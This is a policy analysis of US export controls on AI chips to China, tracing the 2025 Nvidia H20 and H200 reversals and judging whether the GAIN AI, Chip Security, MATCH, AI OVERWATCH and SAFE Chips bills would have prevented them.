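Officials need some freedom to revise chip rules, because Nvidia can design around published limits and buyers can stockpile chips before new limits take effect. A TPP threshold fixed in law might also become obsolete, as the computer speed limits of the 1990s did.

Redesigned chips and stockpiling are reasons to make limits easy to tighten, but not easy to loosen. Title VI separates the two by letting EPA speed up a phase-out while leaving most delays to Congress. Copying that approach completely would work badly for chips, because obsolete limits should be relaxed. Congress dealt with this problem in 1997 by letting presidents raise the computer threshold after a report and a waiting period.

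Changes in technology also explain few of the reversals. The H20 was the same chip in April and August 2025, and Chinese companies still could not match the H200 when Trump approved it.

Flexibility is also less useful when officials disagree about the goal. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, said in July 2025 that the White House had "no real leadership on this issue". By late 2026 the Commerce Department and the Treasury openly disagreed about chip exports.

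### Have chip controls become tighter overall?

Morrison Foerster describes a gradual expansion of US chip controls since October 2022. This is clearly true of their coverage, which now includes high-bandwidth memory, foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies and rented chips. Some ozone rules were also loosened over time, so occasional reversals do not necessarily mean that a policy has failed.

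The trend is less clear for the chips that companies in China can buy:

| Period | Fastest Nvidia chips potentially available to Chinese buyers | TPP | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to October 2023 | H800 | about 15,840 | No licence |
| Late 2023 to April 2025 | H20 | about 2,370 | No licence |
| August to December 2025 | H20 | about 2,370 | Licence |
| From January 2026 | H200 | about 15,840 | Licence, with a cap and other conditions |

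By this measure, the limit in 2026 was back near its 2022 level, although exporters now needed permission. But American chips had improved since then. In early 2023 the H800 could calculate as fast as the best chip Nvidia sold anywhere. By 2026 the H200 was less than half as fast as the B200. So Chinese buyers were further behind American ones than in 2023, even though they could apply for much faster chips than the H20.

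A policy that tightens over four years can also be unpredictable in any given year. A data-centre operator deciding whether to sign a five-year lease needs to know what the rules will be during the lease, and it can learn little about that from a trend toward tighter rules with sudden breaks.

### Which causes the evidence can separate

The clearest evidence that the law matters comes from HFCs. Since 2025, under the same president, EPA has kept to the national phase-down schedule but relaxed the limits for particular equipment. Many manufacturers wanted EPA to keep both, so industry's interests cannot easily explain why it relaxed only one. Congress had fixed the schedule but left the equipment limits to EPA. EPA also faced different pressure over the two, because the equipment limits imposed an early and visible cost on supermarkets, but the legal difference is the simpler explanation.

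It is harder to tell how much of the schedule's strength comes from the statute and how much from the treaty, because no large cut took effect between December 2020 and October 2022, when only the AIM Act bound the United States.

Interests mattered even under the same law. Title VI and the Montreal Protocol covered both methyl bromide and CFCs, but growers who lacked good alternatives to methyl bromide persuaded Congress to delay its ban, while bills to delay or repeal the CFC phase-out failed. By then, CFC users had substitutes, and producers had invested heavily in selling them. Because these two conditions occurred together, it is unclear which did more to protect the CFC phase-out dates.

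The 1978 US ban on CFC spray cans lasted for years without a treaty, although American producers lost part of the world market because of it. Maxwell and Briscoe offer a likely reason, which is that few American companies still needed CFCs in their sprays by the time of the ban. The consumer products company Johnson Wax had announced in 1975 that it would stop using them, and others had followed.

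Legal discretion allowed the reversals on chips but did not cause them. The Biden administration had the same freedom to loosen controls and used it almost entirely to tighten them. Trump's priorities, Nvidia's lobbying and China's hold over rare earths all changed the outcome in 2025, but they came too close together for anyone to measure their separate effects. It is also impossible to tell from the record how much a statute would have helped, because Congress has never set a limit on AI chips in law. The CFC dates survived two attempts to weaken them in 1995, but by then DuPont had products to sell in place of CFCs, whereas a statutory chip limit would still face opposition from Nvidia.

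## Bills to write chip controls into law

Since 2025 members of Congress have proposed several bills that would write parts of US chip policy into law. In 2026 Senate Republicans agreed to add three of them, the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, to the annual defence authorisation bill. That bill does not appear to have become law by 5 December. The AI OVERWATCH Act would have delayed the licences for the H20 and H200 and made officials justify them to Congress, but none of the three would have prevented the reversals of 2025.

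### The GAIN AI Act

The Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act would put American buyers first. Companies would have to submit a "Certification of Priority for United States Customers" to export advanced AI chips to China or another country of concern, according to Mondaq, a legal news site. Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, sponsored the act. The Senate passed it on 9 October 2025 as part of its defence bill for fiscal 2026.

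The House and Senate then merged their defence bills and left the act out. Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, attributed this to lobbying by the White House and Nvidia. BIS later put a similar condition into its January 2026 rule on the H200, but it can remove that condition without asking Congress.

The act would have made little difference to the H20 licences of August 2025. Nvidia had designed the H20 for China, and American companies could buy much faster chips, so few of them would have been waiting to buy it. The act could have reduced sales of the H200, which Americans did buy, but Trump could still have approved those sales.

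### The Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act

The Republican senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require advanced chips to have a way of tracking their location. Exporters would have to notify the government if someone diverted a chip or tampered with it. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved a similar bill 42 to 0 in March.

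Tracking chips' locations would make existing controls harder to evade, which matters because smuggling may have brought China about as much computing power as legal imports. But each reversal of 2025 was a government decision about legal sales, which tracking would not have prevented.

Tracking could also reduce licensed sales. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over possible "back doors" in July 2025, when location tracking was only a proposal. In September 2026, the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, made a broader argument to congressional leaders that the bill would strengthen "the perception that U.S. products and services cannot be trusted".

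The MATCH Act covers the equipment that China needs to make its own chips. It would require the Commerce and State departments to work with allied governments to keep this equipment from chipmakers in adversary countries. If an ally did not adopt matching controls, the United States would apply its own to that ally's companies. The Dutch government objected on behalf of ASML, which makes machines that print circuits onto chips.

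The MATCH Act would not have prevented any of the reversals either, since none involved chipmaking equipment. It could still help chip controls last by slowing Huawei, because rival products would give presidents a reason to relax the controls, as happened with computers in the 1990s.

### The House version of AI OVERWATCH

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act ten days after Trump approved exports of the H200. The committee passed it 42 to 2 in January 2026. In June Mast filed a revised text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), as a proposed addition to the House defence bill, though filing an amendment does not guarantee a vote on it.

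The June text divides data-centre chips into two groups. "Covered" chips, such as the H200, would need a licence for China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and any other arms-embargoed country that the secretary of state designated. At least 30 days before approving a licence, Commerce would have to send two congressional committees the application and the proposed licence. For applications it sent between 10 July and 7 September, when Congress is often away, the wait would be 60 days. Commerce would also have to certify that the sale would not:

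- support the buyer country's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities
- harm the US defence industry, including by leaving American buyers short of chips
- reduce the American lead in installed computing power
- harm national security.

Congress could block a licence by enacting a joint resolution within 30 days. Both chambers would have to pass it, and the president would then have ten days, not counting Sundays, to decide whether to veto it. That would leave Congress less than three weeks for everything else, including finding the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. The longer summer wait would not help, because the bill still gives Congress only the first 30 days to enact the resolution.

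Mast's original House bill, the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), included procedures for bringing a resolution to a quick vote. The June text omits them, so congressional leaders could decline to schedule a vote.

Mast took the idea from the law on arms sales, which has required notice to Congress since 1976. Khawam reported that members had introduced about 300 resolutions against arms sales, none of which had blocked a sale. But the State Department consults the committees informally before giving formal notice, and usually waits if a committee's chair or senior opposition member objects. Commerce might adopt the same custom for chips, but the bill would not require it.

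Licences for "restricted" chips would be impossible to get. These include chips with a TPP of at least 21,000, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 21. The H200 meets neither test, although its performance density of about 19.5 is close to the threshold. The B200's TPP is well above 21,000.

The group also includes slower chips that first went on sale after 1 January 2026, if they exceed the thresholds BIS set in October 2023. This would rule out the B30A, the weaker Blackwell chip Nvidia was designing for China, even though its TPP is probably below 21,000.

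Under the bill, Nvidia could still design new versions of the H20 for China and apply for licences to sell them, although Khawam concluded that companies could no longer design chips around the rules. A new chip with the H20's TPP and density would fall just below the October 2023 thresholds, so the ban would not apply. But it would count as covered if it had the H20's memory bandwidth, which is nearly three times the bill's limit.

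### The Senate version

Banks and Warren introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) on 30 April with two more senators from each party. It has the same certifications, waiting periods and two groups of chips as the June House text. But it has no joint resolution, so Congress would receive a warning without any special power to act on it. This difference matters less than it seems, given the record on arms sales.

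The certification about the buyer may be the stronger check in both texts. Officials would have to certify that the US government had no information indicating that the buyer had ever supported the Chinese military. The companies that Commerce approved to buy H200s included Tencent, which the Defense Department lists as a "Chinese Military Company". It is hard to see how an official could honestly have certified Tencent.

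Both texts would also cancel existing licences for China and block new ones until 14 days after the administration sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. Neither sets a deadline for the strategy, so the administration could end the freeze quickly if it wanted to sell chips, or leave it in place indefinitely.

The version for the defence bill seems to be weaker. In Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), a press release from 14 July, Banks said it would extend the ban on the most advanced chips for 18 months and write the controls in the January rule into law. Before licensing less advanced chips, Commerce would have to certify that the exports would not:

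- undermine American supply or divert chipmaking capacity
- violate existing controls on buyers and uses
- give unauthorised users remote access.

The "existing controls" standard is easier to meet than the one in the April text, because Commerce had approved Tencent under those controls. Banks did not list the cancellation of existing licences among the key provisions or mention the January rule's cap on quantity.

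### What a future president could still change

The table compares a president's options under current rules with those under the July version, as Banks described it.

| Decision | Current rules | Senate version of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse or revoke H200 licences | At any time | At any time |
| License H200s for China | At any time, if BIS is satisfied with the conditions | After certification to Congress |
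| Drop the H200 conditions | New BIS rule | New act of Congress, for conditions in the bill |
| License Blackwell chips for China | At any time | After 18 months |
| Drop the November 2026 limits on remote access | New BIS rule | New BIS rule |

If Trump signed the bill on 31 December 2026 and the 18 months began that day, the Blackwell ban would end around 30 June 2028. The next president takes office on 20 January 2029, so Trump could approve Blackwell sales in his last seven months. By then the chips would be older than the H200 was when he approved it, making it easier to argue that they were no longer sensitive.

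Banks did not say when the 18 months would begin. The April text set no end date for the ban but let BIS change the thresholds 24 months after the administration submitted its strategy, provided it consulted Congress for 30 days and won a majority vote of an interagency committee. If the 18 months also began when the strategy was submitted, submitting it after 20 July 2027 would leave the decision to the next president.

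The certifications would restrain only an administration that took them seriously, since officials would be judging their own decisions. The April text would add the new section to the Export Control Reform Act, whose exemption from ordinary court review would probably apply. An administration could also stop enforcing the law, as Commerce did with the AI Diffusion Rule. That would be harder to defend if Congress had written the limit, but opponents might still struggle to find someone with the right to sue.

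### Would the bills have prevented the reversals of 2025?

The table assumes each bill was law throughout 2025. It also includes the SAFE Chips Act, a simpler bill from December 2025. According to The Star's *Trump’s decision to sell AI chips to China under pressure* (2026), the act would make Commerce deny all licences to export advanced chips to China for 30 months.

| Bill | H20 restricted, April | AI Diffusion Rule abandoned, May | H20 licensed, August | H200 approved, December |
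|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI | No effect | No effect | Little effect | Possibly fewer sales |
| Chip Security | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| MATCH | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| AI OVERWATCH, House text of June 2026 | Licence needed from the start | No effect | Delayed by 60 days | Delayed by at least 30 days |
| AI OVERWATCH, Senate text of April 2026 | Licence needed from the start | No effect | Delayed by 60 days | Delayed by at least 30 days |
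| AI OVERWATCH, Senate version of July 2026 | Unclear | No effect | Certification, if the H20 counted | Certification first |
| SAFE Chips | No effect | No effect | Prevented, if the H20 counted as advanced | Prevented |

None of the bills would stop a president from tightening controls, as the April restriction did. Under the House text, Nvidia would have needed licences for the H20 even before April because of the chip's fast memory. The government could still have suddenly stopped approving licences, but Nvidia might have built up less stock if it had never been able to sell the chip without them.

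Commerce began issuing H20 licences on 8 August 2025. If it had notified Congress that day under the House or April Senate text, it could not have approved any licences until 7 October. By then Beijing was discouraging purchases, so Nvidia would have lost few sales to the delay. Congress would have been very unlikely to muster a veto-proof majority against the licences, although the buyer certification might have blocked some of them.

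None of the bills would have kept the AI Diffusion Rule in force. The House and April Senate texts would have loosened controls outside China by exempting "trusted" American companies from some licence requirements for data centres in most of the world. These companies would have to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States, as the AI Diffusion Rule also required, but would face no limit on how much they could place in any one country.

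The firmest limit in the AI OVERWATCH Act is its ban on selling Blackwell chips to China, which Trump had already kept from China throughout 2025. The July version of the bill would therefore write into law a restriction that had held, along with the conditions that came out of the H200 reversal. It could still prevent a future reversal, since only opposition from Trump's advisers had stopped Blackwell sales.

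Congress has set firmer limits before. The notice requirement for computer exports in the fiscal 1998 defence act only slowed the president down. The next year's act, passed after concerns about technology reaching China, classified commercial satellites as weapons and moved their licensing from Commerce to the State Department. Congress did not let the president reverse this until 2013, and even then it kept the ban on exports to China. The ozone phase-out dates are also limits that the president cannot lift without Congress.

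### The fiscal 2027 defence bill

The House Armed Services Committee approved its nearly $1.15 trillion defence bill by 44 votes to 12 on 4 June 2026, according to MeriTalk. The full House had passed it by mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared it with a Senate bill that had only been through committee.

Senate Republicans planned to add the three chip bills to the defence bill through a manager's amendment, a package of changes that a bill's leaders agree on in advance. But on 14 July Democrats voted against opening debate on the defence bill because of its cost and because they opposed the Iran war, according to *Tech* (2026), a news report that Senator Jim Banks reposted. On 23 July Senate leaders withdrew the motion to take up the bill, and in September Roll Call described it as stuck until after the November elections.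 Many of the Democrats blocking the defence bill wanted the chip bills to pass. Warren and Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer called for votes on them while Xi was visiting Washington in September.

The White House had not taken a public position on the Senate package by mid-July. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had opposed the House version in January. He replied "Correct" to a social media post that called it an assault on presidential authority. In September a White House spokesman defended the administration's record, saying it had introduced "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history".

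The Star expected Trump to veto the House bill if it reached him on its own. Vetoing a defence bill would be harder, although he did so in December 2020 and Congress overrode him. That same month he signed the HFC law because Congress had attached it to a bill he needed. The chip bills' sponsors are using the same method, but negotiators removed the GAIN AI Act from the defence bill before it reached the president.

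Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed the House bill. Shortly before the committee vote in January, about a dozen conservative influencers attacked it in very similar posts, two of which had the same typo. Mast accused Nvidia of paying for the campaign, but Khawam noted that nobody had established who funded it.

Most of the industry also opposed the Senate package. On 17 November Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, urged Congress to leave out measures that could harm American chip companies (Tiahrt, 2026, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*). The Chinese embassy warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

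Anthropic was the main exception among large AI companies. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Warren in February on the day she announced plans for the Senate version of AI OVERWATCH, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026). The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation endorsed all three bills, according to Rocco's *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*. Supporters also include conservative groups such as American Compass, which called the House bill an example of "America First policy".

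The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any of these bills that has not become law by then will expire, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.
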